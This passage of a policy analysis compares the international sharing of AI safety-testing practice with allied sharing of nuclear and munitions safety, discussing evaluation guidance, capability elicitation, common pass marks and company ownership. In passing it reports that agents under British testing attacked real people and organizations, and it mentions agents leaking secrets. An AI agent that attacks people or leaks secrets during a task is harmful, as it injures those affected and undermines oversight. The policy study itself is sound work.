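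The guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, attempts to break its safeguards, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. These omissions matter because the worst incidents in British tests in 2026 involved agents that attacked real people and organizations. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

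It is too early to know how many testers follow the first guidance. Their published results should eventually offer some evidence, because testers who follow it will record the purpose of each test and any changes to the method.

### How AI differs from bombs and munitions

Allies passed on some safety practices for nuclear weapons and munitions quite successfully. Conditions for doing the same with AI are less favourable in several ways, though testing methods are easy to copy.

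| | Nuclear weapons | Munitions | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does safety knowledge also raise capability? | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |
| Who holds it? | Government laboratories | Governments and manufacturers | Mainly private companies |
| Do agreed tests exist? | Yes, for one-point safety | Yes, for fire, impact and nearby explosions | For some measurements, but without a common pass mark |
| Does the giver have mature practice? | Largely | Largely | Only in parts |

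The exercises show how safety knowledge can raise capability. The American testers' instructions helped the model answer more reading questions correctly, and a customer could use the same methods to get better work from it. The guidance calls this capability elicitation, which it describes as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities". By contrast, a bomb case that opens harmlessly in a fire doesn't make the bomb more destructive. The overlap between safety and capability is a small problem among allies, who usually don't mind if a partner becomes more capable, but a bigger one when rivals can read the guidance. In a separate paper, Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons and ways around safeguards.

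Governments find it harder to pass on safety practice when private companies own the technology. NATO depends on Palantir for changes to Maven, and Britain's AISI lost early access to a model in September 2026 despite its extensive testing experience. Governments can attach conditions when they buy a system, as NATO's partnership for small-arms ammunition does. NATO similarly plans a marketplace for counter-drone systems that it has tested. If NATO had a standard for AI software, a similar marketplace would give companies a commercial reason to meet it.

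A common pass mark would make the biggest practical difference. American weapon designers had a numerical limit to meet for one-point safety, and munitions testers can look up the worst reaction that NATO allows when a bullet hits a shell. The AI network's guidance expressly leaves out how to interpret results, so two institutes could agree on how often an agent leaks secrets and still disagree about whether anyone should use it. Setting a pass mark is difficult partly because the acceptable failure rate depends on the job. An agent that makes one serious mistake in a thousand tasks might be acceptable for sorting supply requests but unacceptable for choosing targets.

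Allies also have less mature safety practice to pass on in AI. Australian submariners can learn routines that the US Navy has refined over decades, whereas the institutes called the testing of agents "nascent" in 2025. Allies are still mostly working out good practice together, and Singapore has taught its partners as well as learned from them. Standardizing too soon may even be a mistake. The testers found the fault in the maths exercise because their methods differed and their scores disagreed. If they had all copied one institute's settings from the start, they could have agreed on a wrong answer.
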